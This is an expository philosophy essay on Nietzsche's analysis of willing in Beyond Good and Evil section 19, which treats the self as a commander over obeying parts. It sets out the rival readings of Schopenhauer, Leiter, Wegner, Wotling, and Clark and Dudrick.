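# The self as commander of many sub-agents: Nietzsche's account of willing and its rivals

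## Nietzsche's description of an act of will

In section 19 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) examined the will, the capacity that people credit with turning a decision into an act. He proposed that willing only looks like a single thing. When someone wills, one part of that person gives an order and other parts obey it. The person then takes credit for what the obeying parts did, much as a governing class takes credit for the successes of its state. Philosophers still disagree about what this description commits Nietzsche to. Some think the part that gives the orders feels in charge but doesn't cause the action. Others think it is a real authority, or whichever part happens to control the person's attention and other mental resources.

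In the English translation, the part that gives the order is the commander and the part that carries it out is the executor. People usually mean the commander when they say "I". The term "executor" can mislead readers who know psychology, where "executive" functions plan, hold back impulses and direct attention. Those functions are closer to Nietzsche's commander, since his executor, with its "executive instruments", obeys.

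### Getting out of bed

A person wakes in a warm bed in a cold room, lies there for some minutes, and gets up. They would describe this as "I decided to get up, and I did." Nietzsche thinks this description makes many events look like one, because ordinary language has only one word, "will", for all of them.

Nietzsche's description begins with sensations. A person who wills to get out of bed feels the state they are leaving (warm, heavy, comfortable) and has some feeling of the state they are heading for (upright, bare feet on a cold floor). They also feel the going itself, the "from" and the "towards". Then there is a sensation in the muscles, which begins by force of habit as soon as we will anything, even if no arm or leg has moved. In bed it might be a slight tightening in the stomach and thighs before the person moves.

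For Nietzsche, an act of will includes a ruling thought as well as sensations. The philosopher Brian Leiter (2009), in *Nietzsche's Philosophy of Action*, phrases this thought as "I want to get up". Nietzsche warns against supposing that any will would be left if this thought were taken away.

The most important ingredient for Nietzsche is an affect, a felt emotional state such as fear or triumph. (The older English translation renders his *Affekt* as "emotion".) This is the affect of command, a feeling of superiority over something that has to obey, which Nietzsche expresses as "I am free, 'he' must obey". The person's attention strains towards a single object, they judge that this and nothing else is necessary now, and they feel certain that obedience will follow. Our person in bed has stopped weighing up another ten minutes, and for a second or so only getting up matters to them. According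 to Nietzsche, this feeling is essentially what people mean by freedom of the will.

The obeying party has feelings too, and these usually begin immediately after the act of will: constraint, impulsion, pressure, resistance, motion. The legs are heavy, the cold air is unpleasant, the trunk swings round and the feet go down. Leiter sorts the experience into three components: the bodily feelings, the commanding thought, and a feeling of power or pleasure that comes from identifying with that thought. His list is useful, but it groups all the bodily feelings together. Nietzsche separates the sensations of the obeying party from what belongs to the position of the commander, and his next step depends on that separation.

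Nietzsche supports his description only with observations that readers can check in their own case, and he hardly argues that command and obedience are the right model for what they will find. His reliance on self-observation is also awkward, because three sections earlier, in section 16, he mocked "harmless self-observers" who believe in immediate certainties. He objected there that I can know that what is going on in me is thinking only if I have already settled what thinking is and compared my present state with others I know. Otherwise it might just as well be willing or feeling. The same objection applies to his own inventory of sensations, thought and affect. Section 19 is best read as a rival description that separates things the usual description runs together, and judged by whether it explains more.

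### One pronoun for two parties

Nietzsche finds it strangest that when we will something, we both command and obey. An officer who orders a soldier over a wall feels what it is like to give the order but only sees the climb. A person who gets out of bed feels both the giving of the order and, a moment later, the heaviness of their legs. Yet they use "I" for both parties, saying "I decided" and "I got up". Nietzsche calls "I" a synthetic term, meaning one that puts different things together, and he thinks it helps us habitually overlook the two parties and deceive ourselves about them.

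A person can give a complete command that nothing carries out. Someone who wakes with an arm numb from being slept on can order it to rise, with full attention and confidence, and the arm does not move. Nietzsche leaves room for such cases, since he says that a person who wills commands something within that obeys, "or which he believes renders obedience". When a command fails, people sometimes refer to the part that was supposed to obey, as when they say that they could not get themselves out of bed.

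Nietzsche holds that overlooking the duality has led to a whole series of errors, and he spells out two. One is the belief that willing suffices for action. He explains that in the great majority of cases, people will something only when they can expect the order to take effect. Someone lying in bed may wish the curtains across the room were open, but they don't will it. They do will to get up, because they have got up on thousands of mornings before. Our orders usually succeed, then, because we mostly give ones that are likely to. A gambler who bets only on near-certainties will win nearly every time, and may come to feel that placing the bet makes the horse run. In the same way, Nietzsche says, the regular success of our orders produces a feeling that the effect had to follow, and we come to believe that will and action are somehow one.

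The argument explains why people would believe that willing is enough for action even if it were not. It leaves open whether the order contributed to the action, since a thing can be needed for a result without being enough for it.

### Schopenhauer's opposite reading

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), whom Nietzsche names in the first lines of the section, defended the belief that will and action are one. He held that the will is the thing we know best. His argument in *The World as Will and Representation* starts from the body, which each of us knows in two ways. If we knew it only from outside, as one object among others, its movements would puzzle us as much as those of any other thing. But we also know it directly from within, as will. On this view, the act of will and the movement of the body are a single event known in two ways, and Schopenhauer expressly denies that one causes the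 other. A resolution about the future does not count as willing, so someone who lies in bed resolved to get up at seven has only deliberated, and does not will until the body moves.

Schopenhauer and Nietzsche draw opposite conclusions from the same experience. Schopenhauer says that willing and acting are really one and differ only when we reflect on them, while Nietzsche says that they are really two and are united only in the word "I". The numb arm seems to support Nietzsche. Schopenhauer could answer that no *true* act of will took place, since every true act of will is also a movement of the body, but that answer protects his thesis by reclassifying every failure as a mere intention. He also conceded that nobody could prove the identity of will and body, because he took it to be the most direct knowledge there is. Nietzsche's account has an advantage here because it offers a reason why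 the identity would *feel* certain even if it were false.

Nietzsche is somewhat unfair to Schopenhauer when he has him say that we know the will "absolutely and completely". Schopenhauer wrote that he knows his will "not as a whole, not as a unity", but only in its individual acts as they follow one another in time. The two still disagree, because Schopenhauer thought each act was simple and immediately known, while Nietzsche thought it was a compound that the person willing misdescribes.

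### Who takes the credit

Once the person is standing on the cold floor, they make the second error, which is to credit their will with getting them up. They also enjoy the increased sense of power that success brings. In Nietzsche's description, the commander enjoys giving orders, and the parts that did the work enjoy overcoming the heaviness and the cold. The person adds the second pleasure to the first and enjoys the total as commander. Nietzsche now says that "freedom of the will" is the name for this combined pleasure.

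Psychologists today call the experience of being the author of an action and its effects the "sense of agency". In those terms, Nietzsche proposes that a person's sense of agency rests on identification, or counting the acts or successes of a part of oneself as one's own.

Nietzsche runs together several steps in how a person identifies with the parts of the self. The person first speaks as the commander, for whom "I" am free and "he" must obey. The person then also identifies with the executor, and so shares in the triumph over the obstacles. But when explaining what overcame those obstacles, the person credits the will and leaves out the executor.

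Leiter instead reads Nietzsche as claiming that a person identifies with the commanding thought, rather than with the moving body, because doing so brings pleasure and power. This reading fits the first step well but explains less about the identification Nietzsche explicitly mentions, which is with the executor.

Nietzsche sums up his account of willing with a French pun, "L'effet c'est moi" ("the effect is I"). It plays on "L'État, c'est moi" ("I am the state"), which Louis XIV, now a symbol of absolute monarchy, is supposed to have said to the Parlement of Paris in April 1655. The court's registers do not contain the sentence, and it seems to go back to an essay that Pierre-Édouard Lémontey published in 1818. The person who wills equates themselves with an effect that other parts of them brought about, much as the king in the legend equates himself with a country that millions of other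 people keep going.

Nietzsche then compares willing to what happens in every well-built and happy commonwealth, where the governing class identifies itself with the commonwealth's successes. Suppose a government orders a bridge. Engineers design it and labourers build it, and at the opening a minister speaks of what the government has achieved. The minister knows that others did the physical work, but he may sincerely believe that his order produced the bridge, and he takes real pleasure in it.

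After a pun about a king, Nietzsche compares the commander to a governing *class*, so the commander need not be a single thing. The commonwealth he describes is a happy one, in which things go well. He does not say whether the commander still identifies with the outcome when orders fail, or instead blames those under its command.

The comparison also fails in one respect. Labourers can object that the minister is taking credit for their bridge, but within a person only the part that says "I" can speak, and it speaks for all the others. If the commander claims too much, no other part can contradict it in words, which may be one reason the error lasts.

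### A society in place of an atom

All this presupposes that a person has parts that can give and take orders. Nietzsche calls the serving parts "under-wills" or "under-souls", and remarks in passing that our body is only a social structure of many souls. A current term for such a part is "sub-agent", meaning a part of an agent to which we ascribe aims of its own.

This account builds on section 12, where Nietzsche attacks "soul-atomism", the belief that the soul is indestructible, eternal and indivisible, which he thought Christianity had taught best and longest. He compares it with the belief in solid particles of matter. Nietzsche thought the eighteenth-century physicist Roger Boscovich had shown that physics could do without such particles, and that psychology should now do without the indivisible soul. Psychology could still keep the word "soul", and he suggests several new conceptions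 of it, including a mortal soul and the soul as a "social structure" of drives and affects ("instincts and passions" in the older translation).

A drive is a lasting disposition towards a pattern of goal-directed behaviour, and it affects how things look and feel. In *Virtuous Homunculi*, Mattia Riccardi uses hunger to distinguish a drive from a reflex such as the narrowing of the pupils in bright light. Hunger urges a person to look for food, and it makes the sandwich on the kitchen table look like something good. Its aim, nourishment, outlasts any particular object, so the sandwich satisfies hunger for now, but it returns tomorrow. In section 6, Nietzsche adds that each drive would gladly be master of all the others, and that the order of rank among a philosopher's drives shows who he is.

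Drives in this sense are subpersonal: they belong to a part or mechanism of a person, not to the person as a whole. The mechanism that keeps a person's blood sugar steady, for example, does not make promises or regret remarks as the person does. Much of the later argument about section 19 concerns how much of the vocabulary of persons, including "command" and "obey", one may apply to such parts.

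Sections 12 and 19 do not fit together neatly. In section 12 Nietzsche describes the *soul* as a society of drives and affects, but in section 19 he describes the *body* as a society of souls. Riccardi points out that Nietzsche does not mention drives in section 19. The manuscript that went to the printer still had the wording of section 12 in this passage, and Nietzsche removed it at the last stage. Riccardi reconciles the sections by arguing that drives have two sides. The organism realises them physically, so they can count as subsystems of the body, and they are also psychological dispositions, so they can count as subsystems of the soul. This is reasonable, and many readers do treat commander and executors as drives, but it remains an interpretation. In the morning scene, the thing that obeys could be a pair of legs or a drive for warmth that gives way.

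Sections 16 and 17 challenge another part of the ordinary picture, the idea that at least the order comes from me. Nietzsche argues that the sentence "I think" contains several unproved assertions: that something must be doing the thinking, that thinking is the activity of a being that causes it, that there is an "I", and that this "I" is the being in question. He counters that a thought comes when "it" wishes and not when "I" wish. Schopenhauer had already made this observation in almost the same words, and the aphorist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg had proposed saying "it thinks" in the way one says "it is lightning". Nietzsche distrusts the "it" as well, because grammar, he says, makes us supply a doer for every deed.

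Leiter applies this to section 19. The order to get up contains a thought that no earlier order produced. If an earlier order had produced it, that order would have contained a ruling thought of its own, which would have needed another order before it, and so on without end. At some point, a ruling thought must have occurred without being ordered.

Paul Heinrich Widemann, whose 1885 book contains the wording that Nietzsche attacks in section 17, objected in a letter the following year that being a condition of something is different from bringing it about. Space is a condition of a triangle, he wrote, but space did not draw the triangle. In the same way, there could be no thoughts without a subject, even if the subject does not produce them at will. The objection seems sound against Nietzsche's claim that calling "I" the condition of "think" falsifies the facts. But section 19 relies only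 on the claim that people do not produce at will the thoughts by which they give orders, which the objection does not refute.

### Neither free nor unfree

In section 21, Nietzsche rejects both "unfree will" and free will in what he calls the superlative, metaphysical sense. Free will in that sense would require people to bear the entire responsibility for their actions, leaving none to God, the world, ancestors, chance or society, and so to be the cause of themselves. Nietzsche compares this to Baron Munchausen, the tall-tale hero who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The idea of an "unfree will", he says, misuses cause and effect by treating them as things, as if a cause pressed and pushed until it produced its effect. He regards cause and effect as conventional fictions that are useful for describing events and communicating, but not for explaining. He concludes that in real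 life there are only strong and weak wills.

Nietzsche does not say in section 21 what makes a will strong. Section 19 suggests that in a strong will the orders are clear and the parts carry them out, but he does not draw the connection himself. At the end of section 19 he places willing within the sphere of morals, by which he means the theory of relations of supremacy, or which parts of a living thing rank above others.

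This makes it more noticeable that Nietzsche leaves the chief relation of supremacy in the passage so vague. He never says who the commander is. According to some sentences the person commands, but the person also obeys, and the ruling thought and the affect are ingredients of willing rather than somebody who wills. Nor does he say whether the command has any effect. Willing is not enough to make someone get up, and Leiter goes further, holding that the experience of willing does not cause the act at all, which other readers dispute. It is just as unclear whether the parts really obey, like a soldier who understands an order and could refuse it, or only move, like a lever that somebody pushes. In his unpublished notes of the period, Nietzsche describes ruler and subjects as the same kind of being, all feeling, thinking and willing, but in section 19 he puts the under-wills in quotation marks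 and calls them useful instruments.

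## The view that the feeling of command causes nothing

On Leiter's reading, the experience of willing is epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies an action without helping to cause it. Similarly, the light on an electric kettle comes on whenever the water heats, because the same current powers both, but it doesn't heat the water. When the person in the cold bedroom thinks "I want to get up", feels in charge of their legs and then stands, on this view some other fact about them has caused both the feeling and the standing.

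Leiter accepts that the experience of willing is real. On his account, its three components (the bodily feelings, the commanding thought and the feeling of power) together lead people to say "I willed that". Someone whose knee jerks under a doctor's hammer has the bodily feelings but no commanding thought, and doesn't claim to have willed the kick. Leiter offers two arguments that this experience, though everybody trusts it, is a poor guide to what caused the act.

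### Thoughts that nobody ordered

People take the feeling of command as the sign that they willed something. Leiter's first argument applies this test to the commanding thought itself. No earlier order produced that thought, so nobody feels that they willed it. By their own test, people did not will the thought, although they count the act that follows it as willed. Leiter allows that some thoughts follow an experience of willing, as when someone sets out to do a sum in their head, so he limits his claim to the thought that starts such a chain.

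The argument does not depend on physiology, and most people who try to catch themselves ordering a thought will probably accept its starting point. Leiter concludes that willing does not cause our actions in a way that would justify holding people morally responsible for them. He allows an exception if Nietzsche was a compatibilist, someone who thinks people can be responsible for acts determined by earlier events, but he is sure that Nietzsche was not.

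The claim that the command does not cause itself is weaker than the claim that it causes nothing. Russell (2011), in *Consciousness, Self-Control, and Free Will in Nietzsche*, points out that the stronger claim needs the extra premise that only something that causes itself can cause anything else. That premise is false, because an alarm clock does not set itself but still wakes people up.

### Cornaro's diet

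Leiter finds the second argument in *Twilight of the Idols*, which Nietzsche wrote in 1888. It depends on what Leiter calls the Doctrine of Types, the claim that each person has a fixed psychological and physical constitution that makes them a particular type of person. "Type-facts" are facts about this constitution, such as a person's metabolism or the strength of their unconscious drives. According to Leiter, Nietzsche uses these facts to explain both what people do and what they consciously think beforehand.

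Nietzsche's example is Luigi Cornaro, an Italian who wrote a famous book recommending his own meagre diet as the way to a long and happy life. Cornaro thought that he lived long because he ate little. Nietzsche thought that an extraordinarily slow metabolism explained both facts. Cornaro needed very little food and fell ill when he ate more, so he had no real choice about his diet. Leiter describes the general pattern as one in which a hidden cause produces two things that regularly occur together, and people mistake one for the cause of the other. Nietzsche saw the same mistake in every morality that promises happiness in return for good conduct. He thought that a sound constitution causes people both to behave in certain ways by instinct and to be happy.

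In the case of willing, the command corresponds to the diet and the act to the long life. Nietzsche comes close to drawing this parallel himself in the same chapter, where he writes that the will no longer moves anything and that "it merely accompanies events; it can also be absent". He also says that there are no mental causes at all. These lines are Leiter's best evidence, and nothing in section 19 goes as far. Leiter thinks the denial of all mental causes is too strong, since it would be strange if no conscious belief ever helped to explain an action. He defends only the claim about the experience of willing, and only for acts that people might praise or blame.

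His reading also makes sense of section 21, where Nietzsche rejects "unfree will" along with free will. If the will causes nothing, it makes no difference whether it is free.

Self-control looks like a hard case for Leiter, because someone who drags themselves out of bed against a strong wish to stay there seems to be using their will on themselves. He answers with section 109 of *Daybreak* (1881), where Nietzsche says that it is not in our power whether we want to fight a strong drive. When we think we are complaining about the drive, Nietzsche says, a rival drive is complaining, and our intellect is only the rival's "blind instrument". The stronger drive wins, and Leiter concludes that the intellect is a mere spectator. But calling the intellect an instrument implies that it helps produce the outcome, even if it doesn't choose how it is used.

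The Cornaro story has a similar weakness. If Cornaro really fell ill when he ate more, then his diet did help to keep him well, though that effect depended on his metabolism. His mistake was to expect the same result for people with a different metabolism.

### Idle, or dependent on something else

Leiter's conclusion leaves room for this possibility. He writes that the conscious states that come before an action are either causally inert or effective only in virtue of type-facts about the person. If the command is inert, the person would have got up without it, but if it works through underlying traits, the person might have stayed in bed without it, and the traits explain why the command occurred and why it worked.

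Leiter's phrase covers two ways a command could depend on underlying traits. In the first, which Leiter calls the will as a secondary cause, the person's constitution produces the command and the command gets them up. In the second, the command helps to move the legs, but because of some feature other than its being a conscious command. Similarly, a thick letter wedged under a door holds it open because of its thickness, whatever its contents. Philosophers call a feature of an event "type-epiphenomenal" when the event causes something, but not because of that feature.

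When a reader of his blog asked why this last version would threaten free will, Leiter replied that willing just is a certain kind of conscious experience, so if the event does not cause anything by being conscious, the experience of willing does not cause anything by being an experience of willing. He added that he was typing in haste and worried that the point relied on an ambiguity in his book's description of type-epiphenomenalism.

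A reviewer of Paul Katsafanas's book *The Nietzschean Self* states the same thought more carefully: the interpretations we are conscious of may affect our motives, but not *because* we are conscious of them. This second claim needs an argument, and Telech and Leiter (2016), in *Nietzsche and Moral Psychology*, do not find a conclusive one. A conscious thought has to engage some subpersonal mechanism before it can change what anyone does, but they see no reason why this alone should mean that the mechanism does all the causing. The mechanism might do so, they say, if it were always enough to produce the effect even when the conscious thought was absent.

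Telech and Leiter also deny that type-facts alone fix behaviour. In a comparison they borrow, a tomato seed will never grow into an apple tree, but water, sun and pests still affect whether the plant flourishes or wilts. If a person's constitution works like this, it limits what they can do without settling everything they will do, and a command could still make a difference within those limits.

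### Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation

Russell reports that in 2007 Leiter found Nietzsche's texts ambiguous about whether the will is idle or a secondary cause. Leiter chose the idle will on grounds of charity, arguing that interpreters should credit Nietzsche with whichever view both fits his texts and is more likely to be true. He thought experimental psychology favoured the idle will, relying on the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and the psychologist Daniel Wegner, whose theory is the closest modern one to the view Leiter finds in Nietzsche.

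Wegner set out his theory of "apparent mental causation" in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). It holds that unconscious mechanisms produce both a person's thought about an act and the act itself. The person notices the thought and then the act, infers that the first caused the second, and experiences this inference as the feeling of having willed the act. According to Wegner, people draw the inference when the thought comes just before the act, is consistent with it, and no other cause of the act is apparent.

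All three conditions normally hold when someone gets out of bed. The thought "I'll get up now" occurs, the person gets up, and nothing else seems to have caused the movement. The feeling should weaken if the thought comes only after they are upright, if they had been thinking about staying in bed, or if somebody was pulling them by the arm. Wegner supports the theory with experiments in which people feel they caused things they did not.

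Nietzsche and Wegner agree that the feeling of authoring an act is weak evidence about what caused it, and that people infer too much from the regular sequence of thought and act. If Leiter is right about the Doctrine of Types, they also agree that something unconscious causes both the thought and the act.

But nobody gives an order in Wegner's theory. The thought only has to fit the act, so a forecast ("my legs are about to move") should presumably work as well as a command, and no part of the person has to obey or resist. Nietzsche's affect of command also comes earlier, because it belongs to giving the order, before the legs have moved, while Wegner's inference can be made only once there is an act to explain.

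Wegner's theory also leaves out pleasure. Nietzsche gives people a motive for their mistake, which is that they enjoy the sense of power that comes with success. The inference Wegner describes would work equally well for an act the person found disagreeable. Wegner also explains why someone believes their thought caused their movement, but not why they count the thought, the legs and the success as their own, which Nietzsche explains by identification. Evidence for Wegner's theory therefore supports what Nietzsche says about false beliefs in causes, but does not test his claims about command, pleasure and identification.

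### A hundred mornings

A command that causes nothing could still appear to work almost every time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person's body is prepared to rise on 60 of 100 mornings, and that they rise on exactly those 60. The preparation is complete before any command occurs, and no command contributes to it. The person gives the command to get up on 57 of the 60 prepared mornings and on 3 of the other 40, so they rise after 57 of their 60 commands.

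| | Command given | No command given |
|---|---|---|
| Body prepared | 57 mornings, rises on all 57 | 3 mornings, rises on all 3 |
| Body not prepared | 3 mornings, rises on none | 37 mornings, rises on none |

The person knows nothing about the preparation and can only compare the two columns. They got up after 57 of their 60 commands (95%) and on 3 of the 40 mornings without one (7.5%). Anyone with that record would conclude that the command gets them out of bed.

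A physiologist who could measure the preparation would compare mornings within each row and find that, with preparation held fixed, the command makes no difference to whether the person rises. The person always rises on prepared mornings and never on unprepared ones, with or without a command.

The misleading 95% comes entirely from when the person gives commands. If they had given the same 60 commands without regard to preparation, 36 would have fallen on prepared mornings and 24 on unprepared ones. They would then have risen after 60% of their commands and on 60% of the mornings without one, and it would have been clear that the commands had no effect.

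This example uses numbers to illustrate the point about expected obedience in *Beyond Good and Evil*. It doesn't settle why the commands cluster on mornings when the body is ready, because two explanations would produce the same table. The body's readiness might also prompt the thought of getting up, as Cornaro's metabolism governed how much he ate. Leiter's second argument needs this kind of common cause. Or the person might have learned to sense when their legs are ready and give no order until then, as Nietzsche's word "expected" suggests.

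The three prepared mornings with no command matter most for Leiter. They match Nietzsche's remark that the will can also be absent, and they meet the condition that Telech and Leiter set, because the person rises without the conscious state. If the person had stayed in bed on those three mornings, the command would be indispensable, since they would rise on all 57 prepared mornings with it and on none of the 3 without it. It would still not be enough for rising, because it would fail on the three unprepared mornings, and the person would rise after 57 of 60 commands, as before. That 95% record of obedience can tempt people to think that willing is enough in either case. Nietzsche's explanation of the error therefore gives no reason to prefer the view that the command causes nothing.

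The argument also depends on the preparation coming before the command. If the command had produced the preparation, comparing mornings within a row would hide the command's influence, just as a light switch seems to do nothing if one compares only moments when the current is already flowing. The table alone cannot show which came first, so the example illustrates Leiter's view but is not evidence for it.

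### What section 19 denies

The error Nietzsche names in section 19 is the belief that willing *suffices* for action. Telech and Leiter also describe his target as the popular view that the will is a unified thing sufficient for causing action. Someone can reject that view and still think that commands help cause action.

Nietzsche goes further when he says that the person credits their own will with overcoming obstacles that the executor overcame. But people can take too much credit for something they did contribute to. His comparison with a governing class also suggests that the will contributes. A government's order can't build a bridge by itself, but the engineers might never have started without it.

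Leiter could reply that Nietzsche is only describing how willing feels, and that "command" and "obey" belong to the description. His main defence is that section 19 has to be read alongside the other books. In *Clark and Dudrick on BGE 19* (2009), a reply to two philosophers who limit the passage to cases of resisting temptation, he calls the evidence for his view of Nietzsche overwhelming and says that section 19 fits well with it. This is a fair way to read a philosopher, but the claim that commands do nothing then has to come from *Twilight of the Idols*. The abstract of Leiter's 2007 article *Nietzsche's Theory of the Will* describes the experience of willing as not causally connected to the action, but qualifies this in parentheses: "at least not in a way sufficient to underwrite ascriptions of moral responsibility".

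A reader of Leiter's reply to the two philosophers suggested that he had neglected the end of section 19. Leiter answered that he didn't see how the ending would help to show that the passage is only about temptation. He may be right about temptation, but the ending causes a problem for his own account of identification. He says that people identify with the commanding thought. If that thought causes nothing, and the person is only what they identify with, then the person did not get themselves up. This gives force to a question Leiter asks elsewhere, which is how he could be responsible for his actions if his thoughts and his will do not cause them.

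At the end of the section, however, Nietzsche says that the person who wills also identifies with the executor, which certainly does something. On that description, "I got up" can be true even if the command caused nothing, because the part that produced the movement is also part of what the person calls "I". This does not show that anyone is morally responsible for getting up.

### Objections, and what Leiter has conceded

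Those who deny that Nietzsche was an epiphenomenalist also point to other passages. Russell relies on section 360 of *The Gay Science*, from the part that Nietzsche added in 1887. In it, Nietzsche distinguishes the cause of acting, a quantity of dammed-up energy waiting for some use, from the cause of acting in a particular way. Purposes are causes of the second kind, which direct the energy but don't supply it. Russell takes these purposes to be conscious intentions, and notes that Nietzsche often denies them even this smaller role. If Russell is right, Nietzsche treated conscious purposes as secondary causes about a year before he wrote that the will merely accompanies events. He may have changed his mind, or exaggerated in the later book. *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives* (2015) goes further and claims that he never had a coherent account of how thought relates to action, in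 which case no reading will fit all the passages.

Chouraqui (2018), in *On the Place of Consciousness within the Will to Power*, objects that if consciousness caused nothing, it would be an exception to Nietzsche's hypothesis that all events are will to power, roughly a striving to grow and to discharge strength. Leiter doubts that Nietzsche accepted the strong form of this hypothesis in the works he chose to publish. Chouraqui also draws on Leiter's explanation of why Nietzsche praises "freedom". Leiter thinks Nietzsche is using the word's appeal to promote a new ideal, hoping to change his readers. If words can change readers, Chouraqui argues, then some conscious states have effects. Leiter can agree, since he describes the change as a causal process in which emotion matters and free choice does not. The objection refutes the claim that *all* consciousness causes nothing, but it does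 not refute the narrower claim about willing.

Chouraqui is also dissatisfied with the secondary-cause reading. Nietzsche rejected the idea of a first cause, so every cause is secondary, and calling conscious acts secondary causes only places them somewhere in a causal chain. That is not very informative, but it is enough to contradict the view that conscious acts cause nothing.

The argument from charity is the weakest part of Leiter's case. Russell objects that Nietzsche's and Wegner's examples show only that the feeling of willing sometimes misleads people, not that it always does. Leiter has conceded that if research fails to support the view that this feeling causes nothing, charity may favour the other reading.

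Leiter has made larger concessions too. His book *Nietzsche on Morality* (2002) said that Nietzsche treats all of conscious life as epiphenomenal. In *More on Katsafanas on Nietzsche, Consciousness, and Agency* (2010), he called this a mistake and illustrated it with the case of Anna O., whom he describes as a patient of Freud's. She was distressed whenever she saw a glass of water on a table, because she had once watched a dog drink from one and had repressed the memory but not the disgust. Her conscious perception of the glass helped to cause her distress. Leiter accepts many causes of this kind and denies only that any experience of willing is among them.

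Katsafanas then asked why a conscious choice could not play the same role, and suggested that Leiter might be ruling out only choices that nothing earlier had determined. Leiter agreed. But a choice that is determined by earlier facts and then affects what the person does is a secondary cause, unlike the light on the kettle. Leiter still denies that such a choice gives people the kind of control that moral responsibility requires, but he can deny this even if the choice affects what they do.

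Responsibility was also Nietzsche's main concern in *Twilight of the Idols*. As Itaparica (2026) reads the chapter on errors, priests turned common mistakes about mental causes into a theory of action to assign guilt. They needed every act to come from consciousness to do this, so Nietzsche could oppose them by showing that many acts do not.

Telech and Leiter end with a thesis they call weaker and more provisional than epiphenomenalism. On this thesis, conscious states can cause actions, but the real causes are often hidden from introspection, and people often make up an explanation afterwards. They add, without defending it, that Nietzsche plausibly thought a person's conscious states were more effective the more self-control that person had.

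## The view that parts of the mind literally command and obey

If inner orders help to get people out of bed, something in a person must give the orders and something else must carry them out. Several of Nietzsche's readers treat "command" and "obey" as shorthand for other kinds of causes. Others take the words literally and hold that some parts of a person tell other parts what to do, and that those parts understand the order and comply. The literal reading gives content to Nietzsche's comparison between a person and a state, but it risks explaining a person by positing smaller people inside them.

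### An alliance of living beings

Patrick Wotling defends a literal reading in *What Language Do Drives Speak?* (2011), a chapter in a volume edited by João Constâncio and Maria João Mayer Branco. It relies on notes from 1884 to 1886 that Nietzsche never published. In a note from 1885, Nietzsche calls the human body a "prodigious alliance of living beings". Each being depends on and serves others, yet in a certain sense also commands and acts from its own will. The alliance could not work unless its higher and lower members communicated at lightning speed. Nietzsche also calls the members "intelligences" and "consciousnesses".

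As Riccardi presents Wotling's account, every drive can perceive in a rudimentary way, below consciousness. This lets drives detect one another and so communicate, agree, command and obey. In the cold bedroom, the drive for warmth would register the order to get up and obey it, much as a soldier would. Wotling concedes that the notes are astonishing but believes they express Nietzsche's real view.

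The notes would have seemed less odd in 1885 than they do now. Leibniz (1646–1716) had held that a dominant soul governs each living body, whose limbs are full of other living things with dominant souls of their own. The biologist Ernst Haeckel told an audience in 1878 that every cell has a soul. Alfred Espinas, whose book on animal societies Nietzsche studied, repeated a comparison of the body's millions of tiny beings to the workers in a large factory. Riccardi also points to the sociologist Alfred Fouillée, who in 1880 described organisms as societies of tiny animals. But *A Leibniz-Informed Approach to Nietzsche's Drive Psychology* (Mollison 2023) dates Nietzsche's close reading of Fouillée to 1887 and 1888, which makes him a doubtful source for the notes.

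Riccardi thinks that Nietzsche toyed with this picture and soon dropped it. The notes describe living beings or cells, not drives, whereas in the published books Nietzsche builds the self out of drives. Nietzsche also wanted to "dehumanise" nature, and he complained of a "disguised polytheism" in Leibniz's theory. The dates weaken this last argument. Nietzsche wrote the note about dehumanising nature in 1881 and published a similar warning in *The Gay Science* in 1882, so these texts show that the alliance of living beings fits badly with what he had said earlier, but not that he later gave the idea up.

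His revisions to section 19 are better evidence, though mixed. In a draft from 1885 he writes of a serving will and under-will without quotation marks. In print he put "under-will" in quotation marks, perhaps to warn readers against taking the word literally. But he also added "under-souls" and the remark about a society of many souls, which count against the idea that he was retreating from the language of the notes.

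### What the ruler does not know

In another note from 1885, Nietzsche pictures the self as a group of regents at the head of a community. The regents depend on those they rule, and the boundary between their power and their subjects' power keeps moving. They know rather little about what individual subjects do, or even about disturbances among them. Nietzsche says this ignorance is one of the conditions that make ruling possible, and that we learn from it the value of simplifying things and seeing them as a whole.

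In section 19, the commander's failure to notice the executor looks like vanity, but in the note Nietzsche treats it as useful. A minister who tried to keep track of every rivet in the bridge would have no time to govern, and people who think about each foot as they go downstairs are likely to stumble. Nietzsche adds that the self may need to misinterpret itself to function, which is why he distrusts questioning it directly and prefers to start from the body. If he is right, a person can't correct the commander's mistake just by paying closer attention to how willing feels.

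A ruler who doesn't know how to carry out its own orders needs capable subjects. The order "get up" doesn't specify which muscles to tighten or when, so the executor has to supply those details. This may be why Nietzsche makes ruler and subjects the same kind of being in this note. But the inference is weak, because the ruler's ignorance shows only that the executor is competent, and competence doesn't require a mind. Someone can take a lift to the fourth floor without knowing anything about motors and cables, and the lift doesn't understand them either.

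Nietzsche also says more in the notes than in section 19 about who the ruler is. In 1884 he warned that we can't infer an absolute monarch from the existence of a state, and in 1885 he suggested an aristocracy of equals who are used to ruling together. In another note of 1884 he wrote that the commander confuses himself with his obedient tools and their will. This is the identification he later describes in section 19, and in the note he treats it as a confusion.

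### The right to rule

The philosophers Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick take command literally for different reasons. They argue that a drive outranks others because they recognise its right to rule. Bailiffs relate to a judge in a similar way: they could easily overpower her, but they obey because they accept that she is entitled to give orders.

Clark and Dudrick set out their reading of section 19 in a 2009 paper and extended it in a 2012 book, *The Soul of Nietzsche's "Beyond Good and Evil"*. According to Katsafanas's (2013) review of the book, they hold that a drive has a higher rank "in virtue of being recognized as having a right to win". On their reading, a commanding drive presents itself to the others as having the authority to speak for the whole commonwealth. Clark and Dudrick call this order normative because it concerns what the parts are entitled to do or ought to do, and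 they contrast it with an order that depends only on causes. They borrow the contrast from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished the "space of reasons", where people justify what they think and do, from the realm of causes.

They admit that Nietzsche never says outright that the order of the drives is normative. Their best evidence is section 6, where he writes that every drive would gladly present itself as the *legitimate* master of the others. A drive that merely wanted to win would have no use for legitimacy. But a drive can claim to be the rightful master without any other drive accepting the claim, and Nietzsche mentions only the claim in section 6.

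### Temptation and a disputed pronoun

Clark and Dudrick also think that section 19 describes only actions that people perform against temptation, in which they act on their commitments or values. They find it implausible as a description of all willing. Someone who reaches for a cup of tea doesn't normally feel superior to their arm, but a smoker who has resolved to stop, and who leaves the packet in the drawer, may well feel that they are ruling over something that resists.

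Leiter replies that nothing in the passage limits it to temptation. He finds Nietzsche's description of willing plausible, but adds that even if it were not, Nietzsche might have described willing badly. Implausibility alone would not show that Nietzsche meant something else.

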